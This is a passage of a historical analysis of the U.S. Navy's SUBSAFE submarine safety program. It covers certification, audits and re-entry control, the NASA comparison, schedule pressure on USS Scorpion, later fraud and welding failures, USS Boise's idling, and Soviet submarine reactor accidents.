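Because certification audits examine only a sample, they catch some problems much better than others. Suppose that 13.8 percent of a boat's joints are bad, the rate that tests found on Thresher, and that auditors check 20 at random:

1 − (1 − 0.138)²⁰ ≈ 0.95

Auditors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad joint when bad joints are common, but only a 2 percent chance when one joint in a thousand is bad. The audits are therefore good at exposing a careless yard but likely to miss an isolated mistake. To catch isolated mistakes, the Navy depends on the people who inspect each joint and on their honesty when they sign.

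Once the records are complete, the program manager, who is responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule, presents them to a certifying official. For a new boat, that official is the Program Executive Officer for Submarines, the admiral in charge of buying submarines. The first review determines whether the submarine may begin sea trials, and a second, after the trials, determines whether it may begin unrestricted operations.

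An older edition of the Navy's fleet maintenance manual shows how the certifying messages fit together. The U.S. Navy's *Post Shakedown Availability* covers the yard period that follows a new submarine's first months of service. Its schedule counts from the day the boat leaves for sea trials:

| Day | Who acts | What they certify or do |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | The boat's immediate superiors | Certify the crew and the boat's material condition |
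| −9 | The Navy's supervisor at the yard | Certifies that the boat is fit for the dockside rehearsal |
| −9 | The program manager | Certifies the boat's systems for sea trials and to a stated depth |
| −8 | The submarine force commander | Authorizes the rehearsal |
| −7 | The captain | Begins the rehearsal: two days of simulated operation, one of repairs, two more of operation |
| −1 | The captain | Reports the boat's material condition |
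| −1 | The submarine force commander | Authorizes the trials and sets the depth |
| +1 | The Navy's supervisor at the yard | Reports that the trials are complete |
| +1 | The program manager | Certifies the boat for unrestricted operations |
| +1 | The submarine force commander | Authorizes unrestricted operations |

During the rehearsal, the crew runs the submarine at the pier as if it were at sea, and the shipyard may not schedule work that would interrupt them. During sea trials, every crew member must have the chance to get six hours of uninterrupted sleep in every 24.

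The rules for the deep dive are much stricter than the plan for Thresher's last one. The crew starts the dive with the air supply within 200 pounds per square inch of full pressure. The submarine stops at set depths while the crew checks for leaks and operates the main seawater valves, which Thresher's captain had planned to leave until his second dive. If a rescue ship is present, the submarine contacts it every 100 feet or every ten minutes, whichever comes first, and rises if it loses contact. Each trial also includes an emergency blow.

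### Opening the joint for repair

A certificate describes the submarine as it was on the day it was signed, and any later repair could make it wrong. The Navy therefore uses a process called re-entry control for any work that might change the approved state of something inside the boundary. The process begins during construction, after the first pre-test inspection.

Suppose the pipe joint begins to leak several years later. Before anyone cuts into it, a re-entry form must identify the job and the standards it has to meet. The people who authorize, carry out and certify the repair all sign the form. Someone independent checks that the papers are complete, and the re-entry stays open until reviewers have verified every certification. At Portsmouth, the quality assurance office signs last.

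The audits depend on how long the submarine is in the yard. If the planned work lasts more than six months, the SUBSAFE office sends its own auditors. They come only after the yard has finished 95 percent of its re-entry packages, and they trace at least three critical components in detail. After shorter periods, the yard's quality staff and the submarine force commander audit the work.

Parts also wear out when no one has worked on them, so a second set of rules requires periodic inspections of the hull, valves and recovery equipment, some by the crew and others in a shipyard. If an inspection is overdue, the Navy can forbid the submarine to submerge unless headquarters grants a waiver.

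Certification depends on people admitting mistakes, which Portsmouth's managers had not done in 1962. By 2002 the yard was holding about 140 formal inquiries a year into errors in non-nuclear work. Under an agreement with the union, managers could not use the findings to discipline workers, but they could discipline someone for hiding a mistake. If an error might affect another shipyard, Portsmouth had to send a warning within 24 hours and a full report within ten days.

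### Three offices and the power to stop

The Navy divides authority over a submarine among three offices, an arrangement that *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) calls a "separation of powers". The technical authority, which in 2003 was the engineering directorate that Sullivan led, sets the requirements and has the final say on what they mean. Program managers run construction and maintenance, including cost and schedule, and must meet those requirements. The SUBSAFE office manages the program and audits everyone's compliance.

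At the certification meeting, the program manager presents the case while representatives of the other two offices attend. Any of the three can stop the process until their concern is resolved. The certifying official must also check that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent.

In *Lest We Forget*, Robert Frick, who certified USS Seawolf, the first of a new class of attack submarines, recalls that the Secretary of the Navy threatened to fire him and his superior because the boat might miss its commissioning date. Nearly everyone at the certification meeting said that Seawolf was ready. Frick then asked the head of the SUBSAFE office, who ignored the stares of the others and said "No." This is one participant's recollection, and Frick does not explain the objection, but it shows how the veto let one person hold up the submarine without first persuading the people responsible for its schedule.

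The same division applies to exceptions. A program manager who cannot meet a requirement must formally ask the technical authority for an exception. An engineer with written authority over that subject identifies the risk, discusses it with the program manager and the SUBSAFE office, and decides whether it is acceptable. For a new submarine, the Navy rarely grants an exception to the main requirements, and both the technical authority and the SUBSAFE office must agree. For a submarine in service, the Navy grants exceptions more readily but may attach conditions, such as a shallower depth limit until the submarine returns to port for repairs.

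Headquarters has delegated some minor decisions to Navy offices at the yards, within written limits. But a yard can no longer decide by itself to stop testing joints, as Portsmouth did with Thresher.

The separation was incomplete. In 2002 the SUBSAFE office reported through the head of the submarine directorate, who was also the Program Executive Officer for Submarines. The same admiral was therefore responsible for buying new boats, certifying them and overseeing the office that audited them. The program managers for submarines already in service also reported to him. Sullivan's engineering directorate was outside this chain, so the technical authority was probably more independent than the SUBSAFE office. The SUBSAFE office depended more on its recognized right to object and on its colleagues' willingness to respect that right.

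### New pipes, valves and air systems

The Navy also changed the submarines, because careful paperwork would not have saved a crew whose air system froze. The most important change was a redesigned emergency blow system. On Thresher, compressed air had to travel through long, narrow pipes with strainers that could ice up. In the new design, large pipes carry air from the high-pressure flasks straight into the ballast tanks, and the crew operates the system with two switches in the control room. Ice is less likely to block this shorter, wider path.

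Most of the detail comes from veterans writing in *Lest We Forget*, and their memories differ on points such as which submarine tested the system first. Clifton Snow, who served on USS Flasher, recalls that its builders cut the unfinished hull in two and added a 13-foot section to make room for more air flasks. Dick Vopelak was on duty for a test at depth aboard USS Abraham Lincoln. He writes that the depth gauge barely moved at first, and then the boat began to accelerate, as it should when the air expands.

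The new equipment also brought a danger. Fenton Wells recalls that in September 1964 the diesel submarine USS Trigger rolled about 70 degrees as it surfaced after an emergency blow from 300 feet. He suspected that the system, which was meant to prevent another loss like Thresher's, could have sunk Trigger. Wells was 19 then and wrote his account decades later, so the angle may be inexact, but the risk he describes is a good reason to test the system in a planned trial before a crew needs it.

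Other changes made it easier to stop a leak. Yards fitted valves that could quickly close the openings where seawater enters the hull. Crews could work the valves from a distance, away from the spray, and a separate reserve of hydraulic pressure could shut them even if the main hydraulic system failed. On Lincoln, Electric Boat X-rayed every brazed joint and replaced many that failed. The yard also put spray guards around the reactor control panels, where a jet of seawater might shut down the reactor.

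### The comparison with NASA

NASA began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002 because spacecraft and submarines present similar problems: a hostile environment, complicated machinery and a crew that may not survive a serious failure. Its interim report, dated December 20, 2002, found large differences in who controlled safety requirements:

| | Navy submarine program | NASA human space flight |
|---|---|---|
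| Owner of technical requirements | A central engineering directorate | Each program or project manager, following general policy |
| Power to adjust safety requirements | Program managers have none | Program managers may negotiate them at the planning stage |
| Method of meeting critical requirements | The Navy generally prescribes it | Newer contracts leave more of it to the contractor |
| Tracing selected critical parts before departure | Routine | Only when a specific problem arises |
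| Role of the safety office | Manages the rules and checks compliance | Checks compliance while also advising and supporting the program |

NASA noted that many of the Navy's designers and senior managers go on the sea trials of submarines they have certified. In their annual training, headquarters staff listen to a recording of a submarine hull collapsing.

The study was not fully independent of the Navy. The Navy's SUBSAFE office co-chaired it with the head of NASA's team, and the Navy reviewed the text for accuracy, suggested wording, and supplied much of the evidence in briefings. The study is more reliable on how the rules worked than on whether everyone followed them. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes the next phase, which extended the comparison to Naval Reactors.

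The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, six weeks after the interim report, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives a more independent view of the difference. NASA's managers had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without analysis to support them. NASA's safety offices also depended on funding from the programs they were supposed to check, a weakness that government auditors had pointed out in 1990. The board shared an earlier task force's concern that NASA had no truly independent safety office with the power to halt a mission. It wanted an independent body that could stop flight preparations, nearly the same power that the SUBSAFE office has over a submarine.

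The board examined three organizations that manage high risks successfully, and Eccles wrote in 2008 that it had used SUBSAFE as a model. It did not recommend more paperwork. NASA already had plenty of procedures, and the board complained that they produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus". SUBSAFE also generates a great deal of paper, but its records concern physical facts that auditors can check, and those auditors can stop the boat from sailing.

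Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reaches a similar conclusion in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that accidents often result from poor control over how people design and run a system, even when no single part is at fault, and devotes a chapter to SUBSAFE as a successful example of such control. She emphasizes its separation of powers, narrow goal and reliance on evidence that others can verify. SUBSAFE does not rely on estimates of accident probability because others usually cannot verify them. NASA also found that Electric Boat made little use of probabilistic risk assessment.

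None of these studies can isolate the effect of the certification process, because the Navy improved the air systems, valves and joints in the same years. A submarine with a good emergency blow would be safer even with careless records. The process does explain how improvements last, because re-entry control and repeated inspections keep valves in good condition through years of repairs.

### Why a narrow standard costs little time

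SUBSAFE helps prevent accidents without losing much time. It focuses only on a hazard that can kill everyone aboard and the few systems that can prevent it, so each month of work reduces the risk by a relatively large amount.

Checkable requirements keep the delay small because workers produce most of the evidence as they build, and auditors can examine one section of the submarine while the yard works on another. NASA reported that only about three months typically passed between the start of the dockside rehearsal and the delivery of a new submarine, including several sets of sea trials and a period in dry dock. For an overhaul, the Navy wrote and approved all the instructions for the first sixty days before the submarine reached the yard. A vaguer goal, such as making the boat "safe enough", would lead to arguments at the end of construction, when delay is most expensive.

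SUBSAFE also changes the effect of schedule pressure. In the simple rule, safety work shrinks as the race gets closer. A SUBSAFE program manager cannot cut safety work this way because someone else controls the requirements. NASA summed this up as "no certification, no submarine". Missing evidence will delay the submarine, so a manager in a hurry has a reason to get the records right the first time.

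These savings apply mainly to submarines designed and documented under the program from the start. Bringing older boats up to the standard took much longer. Len Lammers, who supervised the SUBSAFE overhaul of USS Plunger in the early 1970s, recalls that workers gutted the submarine from end to end and that the job took 25 months, a record at the time.

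## How the American standard held under schedule pressure

SUBSAFE takes the least work on a submarine designed for it, and in 1963 the US Navy had none. It had a fleet of older boats under a depth limit and half-built ones in the yards, and it wanted all of them at sea. Over the next five years, it let schedule pressure delay the new safety work on some of the older boats. One of them, USS Scorpion, sank in May 1968 with all 99 men aboard.

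### What the program cost in the 1960s

How much work a boat got depended on its age. For submarines already in service, Duncan writes, the Bureau of Ships made the changes they needed to return to test depth and put off other improvements until a later overhaul. It made few changes to boats nearly finished, which then had to come back to the yard. Designers could remove seawater pipes and hull openings from the start only on boats still being designed.

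Yards had to examine the seawater and hydraulic piping of more than 80 submarines, according to Mark Bradley's 1998 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Callaghan (1987), in *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, a history thesis based partly on interviews with retired submariners, counts more than a hundred separate tasks in the program. The program reduced the submarine force's normal operations for a time because every boat eventually had to spend a long period in a shipyard.

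Bradley, who worked for Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, found cost figures in Navy memoranda. By 1967 the Navy had spent more than $500 million on SUBSAFE and expected to need at least another $200 million to certify all its submarines. That averages a little under $9 million for each of 80 boats. A standard overhaul in those years cost more than $20 million and lasted almost two years, so the program was expensive but not ruinous.

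Time was the bigger problem. Bradley, relying on a newspaper report, cites a Navy study in which the average submarine spent about 40 percent of its life in overhaul. At that rate, a fleet of 100 submarines would have 60 available. Cutting the share to 30 percent would make 70 available, the same gain as buying 17 more submarines. Shortening overhauls was the fastest way for an admiral who was short of boats to get more.

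SUBSAFE was only part of the reason for the long overhauls. In March 1966 the commander of Scorpion's squadron wrote to Vice Admiral Arnold Schade, who commanded the Atlantic submarine force, that the time in overhaul was causing "acute political embarrassment". He blamed the size of the SUBSAFE job, but also managers who ordered materials late and a shortage of skilled workers.

New boats were less affected. In June 1963 the Navy announced that it would finish USS Tinosa late because X-ray images of its hull welds were missing. Callaghan reports that the Navy declined to link the delay directly to Thresher. That same year, the chief of naval personnel told the Thresher court of inquiry that the Navy was building Polaris missile submarines faster than it could find officers and crews for them, and by 1967 it had all 41. SUBSAFE may have delayed some of these boats, but it did not stop the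 buildup.

One reason is that the Navy protected its construction schedule partly by postponing safety work on boats it already had. Bradley (1999), in *Submiss*, a longer version of his article that Moynihan placed in the Congressional Record, quotes an undated Navy status report on why the service had put off SUBSAFE work during some overhauls. The Navy wanted to return submarines to sea sooner and to free yard capacity so that new boats would arrive on time.

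Callaghan's longer-term objection is that safety changes made each submarine more expensive, so the Navy could afford fewer, while the Soviet submarine force was about three times as large. In a long war with heavy losses, he thought, the Navy might regret having chosen reliability over numbers. His evidence on cost is weak. He compares Nautilus, at about $100 million, with the planned Seawolf class of the 1980s, at about $1 billion each, but Seawolf was also far larger and quieter, and inflation explains much of the rest. Rickover had argued in July 1963 that careful work saved money, because repairing a weld costs more than making it properly the first time. He was probably right about new boats, but if a boat already had hundreds of doubtful joints, the Navy had to pay for the repair anyway.

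### A shorter overhaul for USS Scorpion

Scorpion was a Skipjack-class attack submarine with a test depth of 700 feet. It entered Charleston Naval Shipyard for its first full overhaul on June 10, 1963, a week after the Bureau set up the SUBSAFE program. The yard had nearly finished when it received orders to apply the new requirements. Workers inspected the hull and replaced many welds, but they had no authority to install the new emergency shutoff valves. Headquarters judged the yard's interim emergency blow system unfit for service and had it disconnected. The Navy put off work on both systems until the next overhaul, in 1967.

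By then the Navy wanted Scorpion's overhaul to be short. The submarine's squadron commander had warned that a full overhaul would take a record length of time. At Schade's request, the chief of naval operations, Admiral David McDonald, picked Scorpion and Tinosa in June 1966 to test a scheme called "planned availability" or "reduced availability", in which submarines would have shorter, cheaper overhauls more often.

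McDonald's successor, Admiral Thomas Moorer, wrote to a congressman in September 1967 that the Navy normally added the SUBSAFE changes to older boats during regular overhauls. But "urgent operational commitments" sometimes meant leaving part of the package until the next overhaul, he wrote. Such a boat would get a minimum set of safety work and be allowed to operate only to a depth shallower than its design depth.

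A shallower limit does buy some safety, because lower pressure slows a leak and helps air empty the ballast tanks. For Scorpion, the gains were roughly these:

| Depth | Why Scorpion had this limit | Flow through a given hole, compared with 700 feet | Water a given charge of air expels, compared with 700 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 feet | Original test depth | 100% | 100% |
| 500 feet | Navy's restriction after Thresher | 85% | 138% |
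| 300 feet | Leaking valves, by March 1968 | 65% | 220% |

The boat also has farther to sink before the sea crushes it. So the Navy's bargain was reasonable on paper if the boat was otherwise in good condition and any flooding began at depth. The depth limit makes no difference to a large leak near the surface, where the missing valves and blow system matter a great deal.

Scorpion's overhaul at Norfolk Naval Shipyard ran from February 1 to October 6, 1967. Norfolk had only recently started overhauling nuclear submarines, and its first, USS Skate, was using more workers and materials than expected. A submarine repair ship and Scorpion's own crew therefore did most of the work that yard workers would normally have done. The Navy spent $3.2 million, including $2.3 million to refuel and alter the reactor. Bradley calls it the cheapest submarine overhaul in the Navy's history. The day after Scorpion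 failed to come home, an officer added up the labor and counted 23,000 days of work, compared with 40,000 on its sister ship Skipjack, which had received the full SUBSAFE package.

In early 1968 Scorpion deployed to the Mediterranean in place of a submarine that had collided with a vessel in Boston Harbor. It still had no working emergency blow system and no emergency shutoff valves that the crew could operate from around the boat. The crew had 109 repair orders outstanding. The previous November the submarine had begun to corkscrew violently during a test voyage, and the yard had not fixed the fault. On March 23 the captain, Commander Francis Slattery, asked for emergency repairs and warned that another year's delay could seriously harm the boat's condition. On April 5 a Navy officer working on the SUBSAFE program wrote that he expected Scorpion to be fully certified in 1974, eleven years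 after the program began.

With Scorpion, the standard gave way to the schedule, as it had at Portsmouth in 1962, when the yard stopped testing Thresher's joints and told nobody above the boat's captain. This time the chief of naval operations made the decision, and the Navy recorded what it had left undone and restricted the boat's depth in return. A recorded exception is easier to reverse than a hidden one, but Scorpion was still missing equipment.

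### What sank Scorpion

On the evening of May 21, 1968, Scorpion radioed that it was near the Azores and would reach Norfolk on May 27. It never answered another message. On May 22, Navy and civilian listening stations recorded sounds like those of Thresher breaking up, and in October a research ship found Scorpion's wreck in more than 10,000 feet of water, about 400 miles southwest of the Azores. A court of inquiry heard 76 witnesses, and a crewed deep-diving craft made nine dives to the wreck in 1969, but the cause is still unknown.

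Several explanations for the loss of Scorpion have had serious supporters. John Craven, a Navy scientist who led the court's technical advisers, thought a torpedo had started running inside the boat and exploded while the crew was turning the boat around to disarm it. The recordings seemed to show Scorpion heading east, away from home. The Navy's weapons bureau disputed his theory, and photographs of the wreck show no torpedo damage and no debris from the torpedo room.

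A team of Navy structural experts concluded in 1970 that an exploding battery best fitted the evidence. Batteries give off hydrogen while charging, and the recovered battery parts had fragments driven into both their inner and outer surfaces. Rule, a former lead acoustic analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, supports this view in *Why the USS Scorpion (SSN 589) Was Lost 50 Years Ago* (2018). He argues that hydrogen exploded while Scorpion was near the surface, killing the men in the forward part of the boat without breaking the hull, and that the boat then sank for almost 22 minutes before collapsing at about 1,530 feet. The court had called a battery explosion possible but not probable, partly because the battery had tested well that January.

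Schade himself favored flooding through the trash disposal unit, a 10½-inch-wide tube from the galley to the sea. An officer who had been Scorpion's second-in-command until 1967 agreed, and said the unit had let in water before. One of the 109 outstanding repairs was a new latch for it. By the usual formula for flow through an opening, a tube that wide would let in about two-thirds of a ton of water every second even at 60 feet, more than twice the flow through a four-inch hole at 400 feet. Water in the battery could then have caused an explosion, so this account can explain some of the same debris.

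Whether SUBSAFE would have helped depends on which explanation is right. The program did not cover torpedoes or battery explosions, and if the explosion killed the men in the control room, nobody there could have blown the ballast tanks. SUBSAFE does exist for accidents like flooding through the trash tube, and a boat at 60 feet with a good emergency blow system should have had a fair chance of surviving one.

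Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the evidence pointed to causes of Scorpion's loss that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. The court of inquiry had also found that the lack of a full SUBSAFE package played no part, and had rated the boat's ability to recover from flooding "excellent". The squadron commander testified that the boat's other blow systems were more than adequate for its restricted depth. But Bradley argues that the Navy had not learned the lessons of Thresher. He notes that the family of at least one dead sailor sent the Navy letters describing Scorpion's poor state of repair, and he found no sign that the court considered them.

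The court's verdict on the boat's condition deserves some suspicion because it relied on officers who had asked for or approved the short overhaul. Schade told the court that Scorpion's condition was above average, but he also preferred flooding as the explanation, the one that reflected worst on that overhaul, which is a reason to take the theory seriously. The physical evidence for a battery explosion seems stronger, so the Navy's view is plausible. But Sullivan stated that view with more confidence than the Navy's historians do. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)* calls the cause a mystery.

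Moorer's letter also complicates the claim that the Navy has never lost a certified submarine. He described boats with the minimum package as certified, though to a lesser depth, while Sullivan counts Scorpion as uncertified. Sullivan's reading is the natural one, since Scorpion lacked the program's two main pieces of recovery equipment. But it means the record excludes boats that the Navy sent to sea without the full package.

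Scorpion's loss drew little public attention in a year of war, riots and assassinations, and Congress held no hearings like those on Thresher. The Navy quietly dropped the reduced overhauls anyway. In 1995 the Naval Sea Systems Command said it had no record of any such program.

### Standards become goals again

The Bureau of Ships had meant SUBSAFE to end once every boat met the specifications. It changed its mind, Duncan writes, because aging submarines developed faults in new places, and it began issuing individual boats certificates that expired. Someone then had to look at each boat again when its certificate ran out, even if the boat seemed to be running well.

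The program did not remove schedule pressure from the rest of the submarine force. In a letter published by the Naval Submarine League, a former captain of USS Jack recalls that in 1972 his superiors shortened a repair period and ordered the boat to the Mediterranean ahead of schedule, despite his objection that the crew might not finish all the essential repairs. He later took command of USS Holland, a submarine tender, in the middle of an overhaul that had too little money and labor. He asked the force's chief of staff to choose between repairing the ship properly and getting it out of the yard on time, and the chief of staff chose to get it out on time.

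The captain was replying to a retired admiral who had written that he never met such a culture in 34 years of submarine service. They could both be giving honest accounts of different commands. The captain also credits SUBSAFE with dramatic improvements in the condition of submarines, and he does not allege that anyone skipped SUBSAFE work on Jack. His cases suggest that officers kept cutting repairs short where the program's rules did not prevent it.

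Problems inside the program took longer to appear. In 1980 a serious mix-up of materials came to light at Electric Boat, along with welding problems. A similar mix-up had let water into the engine room of the attack submarine USS Snook during its sea trials in 1961. In 1984 the Naval Sea Systems Command ordered an evaluation of the entire SUBSAFE program. In September 1985 it made the Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office (the SUBSAFE office described earlier) an independent organization within its submarine directorate. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and some SUBSAFE components failed in service.

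The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a senior group to examine the program at the places that built and repaired submarines. The space shuttle Challenger broke up during the review, in January 1986, and made it more urgent. According to Sullivan, the reviewers found an "unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and a lax attitude toward keeping each boat in its approved configuration. They also found people starting to treat standards as goals, as the Thresher court had said of Portsmouth in 1963.

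Sullivan blames this decay on success and does not mention deadlines. His explanation is believable, because people in a yard that has not seen a flooded submarine for twenty years have little to remind them why a missing signature matters. Schedule pressure may also have contributed, since lax paperwork helps a manager who is behind. Either way, the standard had begun to slip without anyone deciding to lower it. The Navy caught the problem before it lost a submarine and responded by strengthening the auditors. It was probably also lucky, as components had already failed by the time the senior group began work.

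### False test results and faulty welds

An audit of records works only if the records are accurate, and for about three decades some records from a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, were false. The foundry, later owned by Bradken, cast steel parts for submarine hulls. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, altered the results of strength and toughness tests so that steel that had failed appeared to have passed. Prosecutors counted more than 240 affected batches between 1985 and 2017, when a colleague noticed altered test cards. Bradken agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million. Thomas pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021, and a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison in 2022.

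Thomas suggested to investigators that she had thought one of the requirements, a test at 100 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, was stupid. She may have had other reasons, but this one had nothing to do with a race or a deadline. Rickover had fought the same attitude at Portsmouth, where managers decided for themselves that substandard work was good enough. The Navy never changed its requirement, but for 32 years some of the castings did not meet it. The Navy reported no hull failures from the bad steel but had to pay for extra monitoring and maintenance of the submarines that contained it.

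The fraud exposes a limit of objective quality evidence. An auditor who traces a casting to its origins will find a signed test form, and a forged form looks like an honest one. Testing the metal again works much better. Suppose that one batch in four had a false result and that an independent laboratory retested ten batches at random:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

The laboratory would have had a 94 percent chance of finding at least one bad batch in a single year. A navy is unlikely to do much retesting until someone has cheated, because it takes time and money and duplicates work that a supplier has already certified.

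In September 2024, Huntington Ingalls Industries disclosed that some welders at its Newport News Shipbuilding yard had knowingly broken procedures on submarines and aircraft carriers. The yard is one of two that build American nuclear submarines. The Navy told Congress that the problem involved 26 vessels, most still under construction. Three were already in service, including the submarines USS Hyman G. Rickover and USS New Jersey, and Navy engineers judged them safe to operate.

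A welder who skips a step saves time, and the yard had reason to hurry. The Navy wants two new Virginia-class attack submarines a year and was getting about one, and both boats delivered in 2025 were more than three years late. Schedule pressure was therefore a likely influence, though this doesn't prove that it affected any particular welder. The requirement stayed in force here too, and the company reported the violations itself, but only after two of the submarines had joined the fleet.

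### USS Boise and the price of an expired certificate

The Navy did not relax its standard for USS Boise, a Los Angeles-class attack submarine. It first planned to start the submarine's overhaul in 2013, according to TWZ's *Navy calls it quits on attack submarine USS Boise's never ending overhaul*, but had no shipyard space for it. Boise returned from its last voyage in January 2015. By 2016 the Navy considered it unable to conduct normal operations, and in 2017 its certification to dive lapsed.

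The Navy did not let the boat dive on an expired certificate. It moved the boat to Newport News in 2018, brought it back to Norfolk the next year because other projects needed the money, and later returned it to Newport News. StrategyPage's *US Navy Submarine Scandal* (2026) explains that government yards serve missile submarines first, then aircraft carriers, and attack submarines last. The Navy awarded a $1.2 billion contract for the overhaul in 2024.

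On April 10, 2026, the Navy announced that it would inactivate USS Boise rather than finish work on the submarine. In the U.S. Navy's *Navy announces inactivation of USS Boise (SSN 764)* (2026), the chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said the decision would let skilled workers concentrate on new submarines. The Navy secretary told Talcott (2026), in *Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up*, that the service had spent almost $800 million on Boise and completed 22 percent of the work. By then the boat was 34 years old, a year past the design life of its class.

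Boise is the worst case of a wider problem. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, counts the days when attack submarines sat at the pier with their crews because they were no longer certified for normal operations and no shipyard could take them. From fiscal year 2016 through 2025 the total was 8,906 days, not counting boats on their way to retirement. An average of between two and three submarines were therefore idle each day, in a force that had 44 attack submarines at the end of the decade. Another 6,494 days were lost to delays inside the yards. The government's yards finished only about 11 percent of major attack submarine maintenance on time.

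According to GAO, these submarines are among the assets that regional military commanders request most. In the 1960s the Navy dealt with a shortage of boats and yard space by cutting back Scorpion's overhaul and sending it to sea. Fifty years later it let submarines sit idle instead, at an estimated cost of almost $2 billion for crews and upkeep alone. But the Navy was under less strain than in 1967, when it was fighting in Vietnam as well as watching the Soviet Union, so Boise does not prove that it would keep to the standard as firmly in a crisis.

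Boise was delayed mainly by the wait for a dry dock, workers and money, not by the standard itself. Because certificates expire, a shortage of shipyards leaves submarines idle, whereas a looser rule would have let them operate with overdue inspections. The Navy and Congress can see idle boats and count what they cost, which gives them a reason to repair the yards.

They have had some success. Idle time for boats due to return to service fell from a peak of 1,518 days in 2022 to 166 in 2025. But idle time for boats awaiting retirement rose to 1,260 days that year, because the Navy needs a dry dock to remove their reactor fuel. USS Pasadena, whose certification to dive has also expired, has waited since January 2025 and will not enter a yard until November 2028. It has a full crew, and the Navy uses it to train other sailors. GAO expects 15 more attack submarines to join the line by 2030.

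## Why Soviet submarines had so many accidents

SUBSAFE guards against flooding, but flooding was only a small part of the Soviet Navy's submarine safety problem. Soviet submarines also caught fire, and their reactors overheated at sea or ran out of control in the shipyard, so a Soviet version of SUBSAFE would have prevented only some of these accidents. Haste and ambition help explain several of them, although the evidence is strong for some and little better than rumor for others.

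Soviet secrecy and Western guesswork have both distorted the record. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, examined 54 reported Soviet events for a Nordic nuclear safety program and discarded 19, some because Russian sources denied them and others because they made no technical sense. Kaplan (1986), in *Meltdown at Sea*, had repeated several of the discarded stories from CIA and US Navy documents, including one about a nuclear torpedo that leaked radiation off the American coast in 1972.

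### Reactors without reliable emergency cooling

Radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor's fuel after the chain reaction stops. This heat starts at 6 to 7 percent of the reactor's previous power and is still about half a percent a day later. Reistad and Ølgaard (2006), in *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*, give the power of the first Soviet submarine reactors as 72 megawatts. Just after a shutdown from full power, the fuel in such a reactor would still produce 4 to 5 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about two liters of water every second. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the cooling water escapes, and the fuel can melt if nobody replaces it.

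On October 13, 1960, a steam generator on the attack submarine K-8, which used hot water from the reactor to make steam for the engines, began to leak. The valves that should have isolated the leak did not work. By one account, the crew kept the reactor cool by rigging a temporary water supply. Thirteen men received high doses of radiation, and one of them died two years later.

The missile submarine K-19 entered service the following month. On July 4, 1961, it was taking part in an exercise in the North Atlantic when the crew noticed the pressure falling in one of its two reactors. The captain kept going at full speed. A pipe had cracked, and as the pressure dropped from 200 atmospheres, the cooling water boiled. The control system shut down the reactor, but the fuel kept heating up, to about 800 degrees Celsius.

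The crew had to improvise an emergency cooling system by stripping pipes from other equipment, including the weapons systems, and welding a line from the drinking water supply to the reactor. They worked in teams of three for five to ten minutes at a time, with only gas masks and raincoats to protect them. The line worked, and K-19 headed home on its other reactor. Seven men died of radiation sickness within about ten days, and an officer died three months later. Some Western sources claim 22 or 30 deaths, but *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003), written for a Norwegian environmental group, lists eight men by name, which makes eight the more credible figure.

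According to some of Ølgaard's sources, K-19's builders left out an emergency cooling system because it would have delayed the boat and the navy wanted experience with the new type. Alimov agrees that K-19 had no built-in system, but according to another source, the builders installed one and it failed. Schedule pressure is therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is secondhand. K-8's crew had shown the need for such a system a month before K-19 entered service.

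The crack probably dated from a test of the new reactor. The pressure gauges did not work, and the pressure rose to about 400 atmospheres, twice the design limit. The captain, who was in charge of the test, did not report this, so nobody made the repairs. He may have kept silent because of a deadline or because he feared blame.

Emergency cooling was still unreliable 18 years later, when the navy had long experience with reactors. In July 1979 an operator on K-116, in the Pacific, accidentally turned off the main cooling pumps when he reached for a switch beside him while watching the panel in front. The emergency system failed, nobody corrected the error in the confusion, and part of the fuel melted. The accident apparently killed nobody. Ølgaard suspects a badly arranged control panel, poor training or both.

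### Reactors cooled by molten metal

The Soviet Navy also took bigger technical risks than the US Navy. A reactor can use molten metal instead of water to carry heat away from its fuel. The metal stays liquid without high pressure, so designers can make the reactor small and powerful, but the metal freezes if the reactor gets too cool. The US Navy tried liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, in the 1950s and gave it up after problems. The Soviet Navy chose an alloy of lead and bismuth and put two such reactors in K-27, which became operational in November 1963.

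K-27's steam generators leaked. The steam reacted with the alloy coolant and formed solid particles that could block the coolant's flow, so the reactor's designer required regular cleaning. In May 1968 a cleaning was due, but the navy ordered K-27 to join an exercise. Its officers protested but had to obey. On May 24, while the boat was running at full power, the output of the port reactor suddenly fell to 7 percent. Particles had blocked the coolant, damaging at least a fifth of the fuel elements. Radiation spread through the submarine as it sailed home on the other reactor. Five people died according to early accounts, or nine according to later Russian information.

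K-27 is the best-documented case of the Soviet Navy putting operations ahead of a known safety requirement. But the pressure came from an exercise, not a rush to field a new weapon, because K-27 had already been in service for more than four years.

The navy used the same coolant in the Alfa class, very fast attack submarines with light titanium hulls. In 1972 the coolant in K-377 froze during sea trials. Workers could not melt it or remove the fuel, and the navy dismantled the submarine. In April 1982 the coolant in K-123 froze while the submarine was on patrol in the Barents Sea, perhaps after about two tons had leaked out. Another vessel towed K-123 home, and a yard took eight or nine years to replace the reactor compartment and return the boat to service.

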